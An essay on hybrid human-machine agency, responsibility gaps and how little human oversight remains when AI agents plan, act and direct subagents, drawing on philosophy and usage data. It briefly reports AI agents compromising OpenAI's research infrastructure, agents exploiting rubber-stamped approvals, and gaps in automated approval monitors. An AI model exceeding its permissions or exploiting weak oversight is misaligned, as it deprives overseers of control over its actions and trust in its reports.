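# Hybrid human-machine agency and AI systems that act with little human involvement

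## What hybrid agency means and why autonomy is a problem for it

Hybrid agency is the agency that at least one human and at least one machine exercise when they act as a single unit, called a composite agent. Philosophers who defend the idea usually add that if the unit did the deed, then either the unit is responsible or one has to work out each member's share of responsibility by way of the unit. They developed these views for tools that people hold, drive or supervise. The views fit AI agents less easily, because an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by planning and using tools, may keep working while the person who started it is asleep.

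*Beyond the Skin Bag* (Hanson, 2009) compares two accounts of who carries out the search when a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue. Methodological individualists hold that only individual humans act, so on their account the student carries out the search and the catalogue is an object the student uses, like a hammer or a sheepdog. On Hanson's own view, which he calls extended agency, the student, database, hardware and software carry out the search together, because it needs all of them.

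Each answer implies a different view of who is responsible. If only people act, only people can be responsible for what happens, a position Hanson calls moral individualism. Hanson instead holds the combination jointly responsible because it acted as a whole. He accepts that only its human members know the consequences and have a choice, so he does not hold the catalogue responsible by itself. The example is easy to explain on either view because the student is at the keyboard throughout.

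### Agents, responsibility and the gap

Philosophers and engineers use the word "agent" differently. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) reports on a symposium at which Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a researcher at McGill University, described the difference. Computer scientists use the word for a system that performs goal-directed tasks with the help of tools, reasoning and current information. Philosophers tend to require that an agent also pursue its own ends, whereas the goals of AI agents come from outside.

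*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) uses a less demanding definition of agency, with three conditions taken from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are around it, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to process the two so as to intervene when the world does not match the specification. Only the causal role of these states matters, so it is irrelevant what realises them. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero plausibly qualifies, since it represents the board, aims at a won game and picks moves that tend to produce one. An AI agent that sorts a mailbox would qualify just as easily, which is a reason not to rely much on the definition. Anyone who thinks an agent must choose its own ends will reject it.

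For questions of blame, the distinction between moral and minimal agents matters more. A moral agent can bear moral responsibility for what it does, as a normal adult can. A minimal agent pursues goals based on how it represents the world but cannot bear moral responsibility; Köhler's examples are animals and human children. He assumes, as do most writers on the subject, that current AI systems are not moral agents, but he does not argue for this.

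Responsibility in this sense requires more than causation, since a high wind may cause a tree to fall but nobody blames the wind. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives two readings. On the first, a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. On the second, she is an appropriate target of attitudes such as resentment, gratitude, censure and praise. On either reading, she must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives. Knowledge and control are therefore the conditions to look for when a machine does harm.

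With ordinary machines, it is fairly clear who is responsible. Matthias describes how the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the device will do. Someone who burns down his house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible. For example, a technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. People regard this as an accident and share the cost.

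Now suppose the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with estimates of how hard each crossing was, and uses that record to steer. It falls into a hole again, although no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered after landing. Matthias gives a similar example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. These cases fall into what Matthias calls the responsibility gap. The usual ways of assigning responsibility conflict with our sense of justice here because nobody had enough control over what the machine did.

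Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this kind without a proper warning, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for the particular delay. A reader who thinks the decision to sell the lifts is enough to make someone answerable for the later harm will see no gap.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) describes a harder case, in which an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system had reasons for the attack, though none that could justify it, and neither a targeting error nor confused orders caused it. Sparrow asks who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers of this risk, and they could neither predict nor control the choices of a system that learns from experience. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering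 artillery fire, but if the machine really selects its own targets, the officer did not control the selection. The machine cannot suffer, so it cannot be punished, and Sparrow takes the possibility of punishment to be a condition of responsibility. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

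According to *Responsibility Gaps*, such gaps share a common structure, in which the leading theories of responsibility let us assign less of it than we strongly intuit we should. We may therefore close a gap by revising the theory or by distrusting the intuition. Treating the people involved as a group does not obviously help. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, point out that if no single person has the required knowledge and control of an algorithm's decisions, no group of people has them either. A composite agent also includes the machine, so perhaps it has the knowledge and control that its human members lack. It is less clear whether it can answer to anyone for what it did.

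### Two meanings of autonomy

Much of this dispute depends on what "autonomous" means. Operational autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out a task without human direction while it runs. Köhler uses the word in this sense, which comes from robotics, and explicitly sets aside the Kantian one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes autonomy from capability, since a system's benchmark scores do not show how much user involvement it needs. Moral autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by reasons; for Kant, it is the capacity of a rational being to give itself the moral law. Matthias's lift has considerable operational autonomy but no moral autonomy.

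*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that confusing the two hides human decisions. If a company blames a failure on its system's "autonomous behaviour", the inquiry tends to stop before it reaches the person who granted the permissions, the people who designed the training and the manager who approved the deployment. After its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, Air Canada similarly argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded the customer 812 Canadian dollars.

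Sparrow does not make this mistake, but his argument needs something between the two kinds of autonomy. He grants that a missile that finds its own way to a target raises no new ethical question. At the other extreme, he holds that when an agent acts on ends it has in some sense chosen, nobody else can be responsible for those actions. His robot bomber must have enough of this independence that its commander is not responsible for what it does, but too little to be responsible itself. Sparrow admits that the limits of this middle range are fuzzy, and he leaves open exactly what the machine's power to do otherwise consists in.

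Nyholm (2017) observes in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that a person who knowingly uses a dangerous device driven by a randomising algorithm can neither predict nor control it, but can still sensibly be held responsible for the harm it does. He argues that a responsibility gap would require a machine that is an autonomous agent in some non-trivial sense. If Nyholm is right, operational autonomy alone does not open such a gap, but it causes a different difficulty for hybrid agency. The more a system does without direction, the less its human partner does, and a composite agent needs a human member who takes some part in the action.

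### The five parts of human involvement

A person can take part in several ways, which engineers listed long before today's AI agents existed. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the work of supervising an automatic system into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies a five-part version of this scheme to AI agents: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Planning there covers both what the system is to do and how. With an AI agent, however, the person states the goal and the system works out most of the steps, so it is more useful to divide human involvement into setting the goal, choosing the means, watching, stopping the system and changing it afterwards.

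Baum and colleagues describe an ordinary task to which the division can be applied. The head of a research group puts an AI agent in charge of her work e-mail. The agent handles dozens of items an hour. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and forwards whatever needs her attention. Suppose she can also switch it off at any time. Her position then differs from that of the student at the catalogue.

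| Part of human involvement | Student searching the catalogue | Research leader with an e-mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The student | The research leader |
| Choosing the means | The student, who picks the search terms | Mostly the AI agent, within rules she has given it |
| Watching | The student, throughout | Nobody, apart from the items the agent passes on to her |
| Stopping the system | The student | The research leader |
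| Changing it afterwards | The student rewrites the query; the library maintains the catalogue | The research leader, after reading the logs |

She has set the goal and can still stop the agent, but she does not choose most of the means or watch it work. Baum and colleagues argue that she cannot simply watch more. If she approved every message, she would again be making the decisions one at a time and would lose the benefit of delegating them. If she only reviewed the overall pattern now and then, the review would be too coarse to protect what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. They conclude that she has to do most of her supervising before the agent starts and after it has finished.

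The parts of human involvement that remain vary by task. The technician on Earth watches the Mars vehicle but cannot stop it in time, because the pictures reach him twenty minutes late. At the highest of the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency switch. One part can also lose its value without another. The research leader's off switch protects her correspondents only if something prompts her to use it, and when nobody is watching, that prompt has to come from the agent itself or from an angry reply.

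### Four descriptions of an AI agent

The philosopher David Gunkel sorts responses to the responsibility gap into three kinds. The first continues to treat machines as tools, however sophisticated they become. The second, which is the project of machine ethics, assigns some moral agency to the machines themselves. The third distributes responsibility across a network of people and machines, which Gunkel calls hybrid responsibility. He places Hanson in this third group, along with Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher who studies how technologies mediate between people and their world. But treating a person and a machine as one agent differs from saying that a machine shapes what a person does, so the two ideas are better kept separate.

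This gives four descriptions of the AI agent's role. If it is part of a composite agent, responsibility belongs to the whole, which includes the research leader. If it is an instrument, responsibility rests with the people who make, supply and use it. If it is a mediator, it shapes what people perceive, choose and do, and responsibility stays with those people and with the designers who gave it that influence. If it is a separate agent, the action is its own, and it bears the responsibility if it turns out to be a moral agent. If it is only a minimal agent, we have to look for a responsible human again, and there is a responsibility gap if we find none.

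Gunkel finds a drawback in each response. Strict instrumentalism may discourage developers from building systems that learn, and machine ethics may produce systems that follow rules without the concern for others that we expect of a responsible agent. Hybrid responsibility still requires someone to decide which member of the network is accountable, and members can use the network to shift blame to others. He notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, responsibility was spread so widely that nobody bore it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds a difficulty specific to autonomous systems, which is that the instrumental response assigns responsibility to the operator, and these systems may have no human operator.

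The case for a composite agent rests on links between the human and the machine. Defenders have appealed to an interaction so close that the tool works as part of its user's thinking or acting, a necessary contribution from each side to the action, human goals and supervision, and a shared intention. Several of these links are easy to find in the case of the student at the catalogue. The research leader's goal still guides her e-mail agent at three in the morning, but she is not paying attention to what it does. Does reducing human involvement break the links that made human and machine one agent, and if so, which links, and at what point?

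## How much people still do when AI agents work

The developer of the research leader's e-mail agent could have left her more to do, or less. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts such arrangements by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk-assessment scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts this scale unchanged.

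One example illustrates all five levels, using the same AI model, tools and request. A user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. As an operator, she plans the work herself, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when she asks. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's draft plan, leaves the reading to the agent and does the data analysis herself. As a consultant, she comments on the agent's plan and findings but cannot edit its output directly. As an approver, she can see the plan but not change it, and the agent contacts her only when it needs something from her, such as a password or her agreement to the report's format, while as an observer she receives a finished report.

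| User's role | Choosing the means | Watching | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user, with suggestions from the agent | Throughout | The agent acts only when she calls on it or approves |
| Collaborator | Both | Through a shared document | She can take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | Mostly the agent, after hearing her preferences | When the agent consults her, or when she looks | She can pause the agent and ask for changes |
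| Approver | The agent, apart from actions that need her consent | Mostly when the agent asks for something | She can refuse those actions |
| Observer | The agent | Only if she reads the logs | She has an emergency switch |

The other two parts of human involvement hardly depend on the level. The user always makes the initial request. Afterwards, she can word her next request differently, and the developer can change the system itself.

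The scale describes how an agent was designed, which may differ from how people use it. For example, a user who is supposed to act as an approver but grants every request without reading it is in practice an observer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem and says that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit it. To know how much people still do, we need figures on what agents can do alone and what their users do while the agents work.

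### Task length and running time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of what agents can manage alone, though it is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model would have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

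chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t)))

where a and b are numbers fitted to that agent. The 50% horizon is the t at which b log t equals a. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results on the rest were mixed.

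Horizons have grown quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the start of 2026 with a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide partly because METR had few long tasks to test with. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those.

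*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, which include much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated the times people need for the tasks, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

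The week in a one-week horizon is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent works unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running time can also be much longer than the horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the research leader's agent could sort mail for months without attempting anything that would take a person ten minutes. Both quantities matter for hybrid agency, because task length affects how many decisions about how to do the work the agent makes between human instructions, and running time affects how long it can go on without anyone watching.

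METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's results with records of what agents achieve inside AI companies. Extrapolating METR's data to 1 September 2026 gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which is about twelve minutes. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work.

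Much depends on the success rate we require, however. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success also varies with the kind of work. The same agents fail three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). An agent may therefore do a week's work on one request but need help within minutes on another.

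### How often users approve and interrupt

In ordinary use, agents run for much less time than the horizons might suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

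A person could easily watch a typical turn from beginning to end. But these figures cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude agents that start on a schedule at night. They also predate the models that can handle the longest tasks.

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

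Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends, but so does another explanation Anthropic mentions, that experienced users set harder tasks, which need more human input. Among the interruptions Anthropic sampled, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention, but the lack of one is little evidence that nobody was, since a user may watch a whole turn and find nothing to object to.

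People may not pay much attention to the approvals that remain, either. Users grant 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. This does not prove carelessness, since most requests may well deserve approval. The blog gu-log (2026) nevertheless calls the procedure "security theater" because people approve so quickly.

In March 2026 Anthropic offered an alternative called auto mode, in which another AI model approves the agent's actions. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that, on the figures he discusses, it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. A check still takes place before the agent acts, but no person carries it out, so someone who looks only at whether an action was approved would miss the change.

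Anthropic also studied agents that its customers build on its models, using a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message). People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which leaves room to correct mistakes if someone finds them.

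How much people are involved also depends on the agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the times it stopped, it offered the user a choice between approaches. The user then still makes some of the decisions about how to do the task, but the agent decides which ones to bring to her. If it doesn't recognise that a decision is important, she may never learn about it.

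OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that when its own researchers used agents for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successful tasks involved at least one human intervention. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Both groups build AI systems for a living, and programmers can test an agent's work by running it. In law or medicine, checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it, so the same habits of supervision may not carry over.

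### Agents that direct other agents

An agent can also hand part of its work to other agents, called subagents, so the person who made the original request may deal only with the first agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows for this by defining a user as any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request for an agent's services. For example, if a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to an agent with specialised medical knowledge, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

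On this scale, the medical agent would rank low in autonomy if it consulted the chatbot at every step, even if no human saw the exchange. Its operational autonomy, which concerns human direction, would be high. So we cannot infer how much people do from the level of each agent in a chain. To find out, we have to follow the chain up to the first human and check which decisions and reports reach that person.

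OpenAI's researchers increasingly work with AI agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' working time. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, counting subagents that other agents started.

The ratio limits how much of the work researchers can watch. Even if each researcher spent all day watching one agent at a time, together they could follow less than a third of the work as it happened. In practice they must rely on summaries, tests and logs. When an agent at the top of a chain writes the summary, it also selects what the researcher learns about the agents below. OpenAI's researchers have far more computing power than most people, so the ratio in an ordinary office is probably much lower.

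Outsiders may see even less of the chain than the person at the top does. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that a customer's system sends it, so it can classify a single action but cannot reconstruct the sequence the action belongs to. It may classify an action as fully automatic when a person reviews it later, or as supervised because it misread the record.

### Goals, stopping and updating

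People's role has therefore shrunk most in choosing the means and watching the work, and they have kept more control over goals. OpenAI reports that people still set the aims of its research, choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system. Its agents wrote more of almost everything between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small part of their output.

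People have a practical reason to keep this work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems in METR's November tests, and METR's employees judged none of the designs useful. This division of labor may not last, since OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it intends people to supervise that system too.

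A person who sets the goal can also decide less than they used to. When the user in the worked example is an observer, she contributes one sentence about the economic impact of generative AI. The agent then writes its own research questions, picks the datasets and revises its plan as it goes. She sets only the overall goal, while an operator with the same request would also set nearly all of the subordinate ones.

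People can also stop AI agents' work, and have done so. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which its models trained. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company made these decisions for its whole research organisation, unlike a researcher who halts an agent she started. It acted after the damage was done because nobody had known before then that there was a reason to stop.

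OpenAI then brought the service back with tighter restrictions, and the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Changes like these, made after the fact, are mostly up to the developer. The user can rewrite her instructions or withdraw a permission, but the developer can retrain the model or, as Anthropic did with auto mode, change who gives approval. Yet the developer often knows little about the specific task. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the sessions in their own study.

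## Tight coupling between a user and a tool

Coupling is the continuous two-way interaction that would make a tool part of its user. It is the link most obviously at risk when a person lets an AI agent decide how to carry out a task and stops watching it. The idea became prominent in 1998, when Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* that thinking need not happen only inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers use the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. A quarter turn on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time needed to select the button, while the same turn in one's head takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape would fit. Clark and Chalmers propose that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it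 happens outside. The player and the game form a coupled system, in which each acts on the other, both help to produce the behaviour, and the player does worse without the outside part. The outside part must also have its effect while the player is thinking, so a cause far back in the player's history is not enough.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in the notebook that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. Four features of the case support this conclusion. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook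 when it is relevant, he can easily access its contents, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he endorsed each entry when he wrote it. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. The fewer of these features a resource has, the less clearly it holds its user's beliefs.

The research leader's e-mail agent could have these features when it keeps a record of her appointments, which she checks before agreeing to any meeting, but lack them when it answers messages while she is asleep.

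| Feature | Otto's notebook | The agent's record of her appointments | A reply the agent sends at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use | He rarely acts without it | She rarely agrees to a meeting without it | She does not consult it before it goes out |
| Easy access | He carries it everywhere | She can ask for it at any time | She can find it in the logs afterwards |
| Automatic acceptance | He believes what he reads | She believes the dates it gives | She has not seen it |
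| Earlier endorsement | He wrote the entry | She approved some of the entries | She approved the rules, but not this reply |

The reply sent while the research leader is asleep affects a correspondent without passing through her. A defender of coupling might answer that her being asleep should not matter, because the information only has to be there when the person needs it. Clark and Chalmers point out that Inga keeps her beliefs when she sleeps, and that Otto keeps his when he showers without the notebook. But a stored belief, unlike the reply, does nothing until its owner wakes up and acts on it.

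Another difficulty concerns who starts the process. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, an OpenAI language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy using a database of 58 of his publications. They ask whether the database extends the model as the notebook extends Otto. The model already contained a good deal of information about Clark's work, so it depended on the database less than Otto depends on his notebook. Otto also decides for himself to open the notebook, whereas a separate application searched the database and passed the results to the model. They call this second difference the agency problem, and they conclude overall that Digital Andy is not an extended system.

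Their question was about extending a model, but the agency problem also arises for the research leader. When an incoming message starts the agent's work at three in the morning, she makes no decision. She decided to switch the agent on earlier, perhaps weeks ago. How serious the problem is depends on whether that one standing decision can count as starting every later episode.

### Extension, collaboration and replacement

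Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders*, apply the idea of extension to AI and introduce a notation for extension and its alternatives. Let A be a person and E a tool or an AI system. A[E] is a person extended by a tool. She is still one individual, but E is now one of the resources she thinks with. A+E is a collective in which the two work together and the abilities belong to the pair. A←E means that E replaces or overrides the person.

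Hernández-Orallo and Vold give the example of someone who knows a little of two languages and uses a translation program regularly and interactively. She learns where it fails, corrects sentences that make no sense, and decides which passages to give it. The result can be much better than she or the program could produce alone, and this is A[E]. If she instead hands over a whole text and gets back a translation, the program is an external service, which they associate with replacement, A←E. For A+E, we can imagine a system that translates half the chapters of a novel, decides for itself how to handle the dialogue, and sends her questions about her half. The two then contribute as a pair of human translators would.

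The same three arrangements exist in programming. A tool that suggests the next line while a programmer types fits A[E] well. She reads each suggestion in a second or two and accepts, changes or ignores it, and her choice affects her next line and the tool's next suggestion. A tool that takes a description and returns a finished program is like the service that translates a whole text, so the relation is A←E for writing the code. If an agent drafts a plan, prompts her to choose between two designs and then writes the parts she leaves to it, the relation is A+E.

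Even a tool that suggests lines of code is a more complicated case than Otto's notebook, because the programmer may not have intended a particular line until she saw it. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) introduces the term "midtended" for this sort of hybrid process, which it places between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside things.

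Hernández-Orallo and Vold define an extender as an outside element coupled to a person to improve her cognition, where losing the element would remove at least the whole improvement. The coupling requirement mainly distinguishes extenders from other aids. It explains why they exclude work delegated in a single batch, such as the translation of a novel, whether to a machine or to another person. The requirement about loss does little to distinguish these cases, since a publisher that loses its batch translator also loses the benefit.

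They add that the tool's lack of autonomy is "crucial" for calling the case extension rather than collaboration. They define autonomous systems as ones that perform tasks on their own, so operational autonomy is enough to stop a system from being an extension of its user.

A system can meet one of these requirements without the other. The batch translator has no plans of its own but interacts too little with its user. A coding agent that returns to its user within a minute, as Claude Code usually does, interacts closely with her but may plan and carry out several steps each time. By Hernández-Orallo and Vold's criteria, this is nearer to collaboration than to extension, so more frequent check-ins alone would not make the agent part of its user. Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept that the lines are sometimes blurry, and they allow that a parent may extend a young child's thinking despite being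 plainly autonomous. But an agent that works through the night clearly meets neither requirement.

The classification also affects who takes the blame. Hernández-Orallo and Vold observe that if we see tools as simply extending their users, the users would plausibly remain responsible, and the developer's responsibility may be diluted. That is reasonable for a translator who checks every sentence, because she stays in control. If we treated the overnight e-mail agent the same way, we would hold the research leader responsible for replies she neither chose nor saw, and ask less of the developer, even though she lacked the translator's control.

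### Devices that make or unmake a moral agent

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) extend A[E] from thinking to responsibility. They ask whether a person's status as a moral agent in some area of life can depend on a device she uses. On the conditions they adopt, a moral agent can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation.

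Riku, an imaginary user described by Telakivi and colleagues, cares about other people's feelings but cannot recognise them. He often fails to notice that he has upset someone, so he cannot deliberate about what to do next. A helmet that detects emotion in faces, movements and voices gives him the information he lacks. Once he is used to it, other people can hold him responsible in situations where they could not before. Telakivi and colleagues also describe similar devices for impulse control and for motivation in depression. The technology for many of these devices exists, but the devices themselves are still thought experiments.

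In these cases the moral agent is the person together with the device. The device is a non-autonomous part of an autonomous whole, so Telakivi and colleagues deny that the person and the device collaborate or share agency. Riku decides what to do about the person he has upset. If the helmet began sending apologies in his name without consulting him, it would no longer be helping him deliberate, and the argument would not cover what it did.

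The case of Reko, another of their characters, shows that tight coupling is not sufficient. He installs an assistant on his phone to help with his work schedule, his children's hobbies and his messages to old friends. The assistant is connected to devices he wears. It prompts him constantly, suggests wording and sometimes advises him to drop a task. After a while his choices come from the assistant and he no longer feels in charge of them. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that it has undermined his status as a moral agent. Reko interacts with his assistant at least as closely as Riku does with his helmet, but Reko's assistant controls him.

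Both men are closely connected to devices that affect how they think, but Telakivi and colleagues count Riku's helmet as part of the moral agent and regard Reko as a moral agent whom a device suppresses. They defend this distinction by arguing that we identify a moral agent by certain capacities, so whatever helps constitute those capacities belongs to the agent and whatever blocks them does not. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle responsibility by first finding the agent's boundary, because we must know how the device affects the person's control before we can draw that boundary. They also report the view of Clowes, Smart and Heersmink that the biggest questions about responsibility and manipulation stay the same whether we count a device as part of its user or as an outside influence.

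The research leader's agent does much the same work as Reko's assistant, but Reko carries out what his assistant suggests, so its influence passes through his decisions. The research leader's agent declines the invitation on its own. She can still deliberate and choose as well as before, but she does neither about that invitation. The agent therefore neither gives her a moral capacity nor takes one away, so there is no reason of this kind to count it as part of her.

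### Human purposes instead of close interaction

One could keep the idea of a composite agent without requiring close interaction. In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) argues that AI extends human agency by realising people's purposes, and that it is neither just a tool nor a subject in its own right. An intelligent system may pursue purposes it sets itself or purposes it receives from elsewhere, and he holds that AI always depends on received purposes because autonomous human beings have to set it going. Training data also carry human intentions, mostly as language. Unlike Hanson, Noller holds that people are ultimately responsible for the purposes.

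This is the strongest reply to the argument from autonomy, because purposes last longer than attention. At three in the morning, the research leader still wants someone or something to deal with her mail. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) applies the account to large language models. ("4E" stands for the view that cognition is embodied, embedded, enactive and extended.) It argues that these models take part in human thinking through dialogue and by responding to language, without the bodily contact that a Tetris player has with the game. But the research leader would have to take part in that dialogue too, and at night the agent exchanges messages with her correspondents, not with her.

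We can test the account by replacing the agent with a human secretary. He works for the research leader's purposes, which she gave him, and answers her mail while she sleeps. Yet he is a second agent, and if he insults a correspondent, the insult is his. This is compatible with Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that a secretary or an accountant could embody some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility, because their suggestion concerns the employer's beliefs rather than her actions. Even if the secretary's memory that a meeting is on Tuesday counts as her belief, it does not follow that she has done whatever he does on Tuesday.

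Noller can reply that the secretary has purposes of his own and the AI agent has none. This fact about the secretary distinguishes the two, but it doesn't explain what connects the research leader to the machine closely enough to make them one agent. A mousetrap also has no purposes of its own and serves those of the person who set it. If that were enough, the mousetrap would be part of that person's agency too, and calling something an extension would mean little more than calling it an instrument. Noller would resist the comparison, because people also contribute to AI through the data they produce. But a great many people wrote the text that a language model learned from, and their purposes give the model no special tie to the research leader.

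The e-mail agent may also serve purposes other than hers. Noller discusses an objection from Haraldsen, who argues that companies design many digital systems to advance interests that differ from their users'. If the developer had trained the agent to steer meetings towards its own video service, a reply that did so would extend the developer's agency at least as much as hers.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies the same facts differently. It calls an agent "delegated" if someone keeps the authority to revoke or override its goals, and autonomous only if nobody does. A self-driving car is delegated when its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives itself. If the owner sets an agent's goals and then gives up all authority over their pursuit, the agent is autonomous, even though its goals came from a human. The e-mail agent is delegated,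 and delegation takes two parties, one to give the task and one to carry it out. We would therefore expect a servant of the user, as well as a part of the user, to have its purpose set from outside.

Clark and Chalmers's emphasis on the here and now offers a better way to tell whether a machine is part of a person or her servant. It is a part if its output feeds into what she herself thinks and does next. The same AI agent may therefore be both at different times. It works as part of the research leader's memory when she asks it which week she promised a draft and plans her day by the answer, but as a servant when it declines an invitation in her name overnight.

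### Feeling that an agent's acts are one's own

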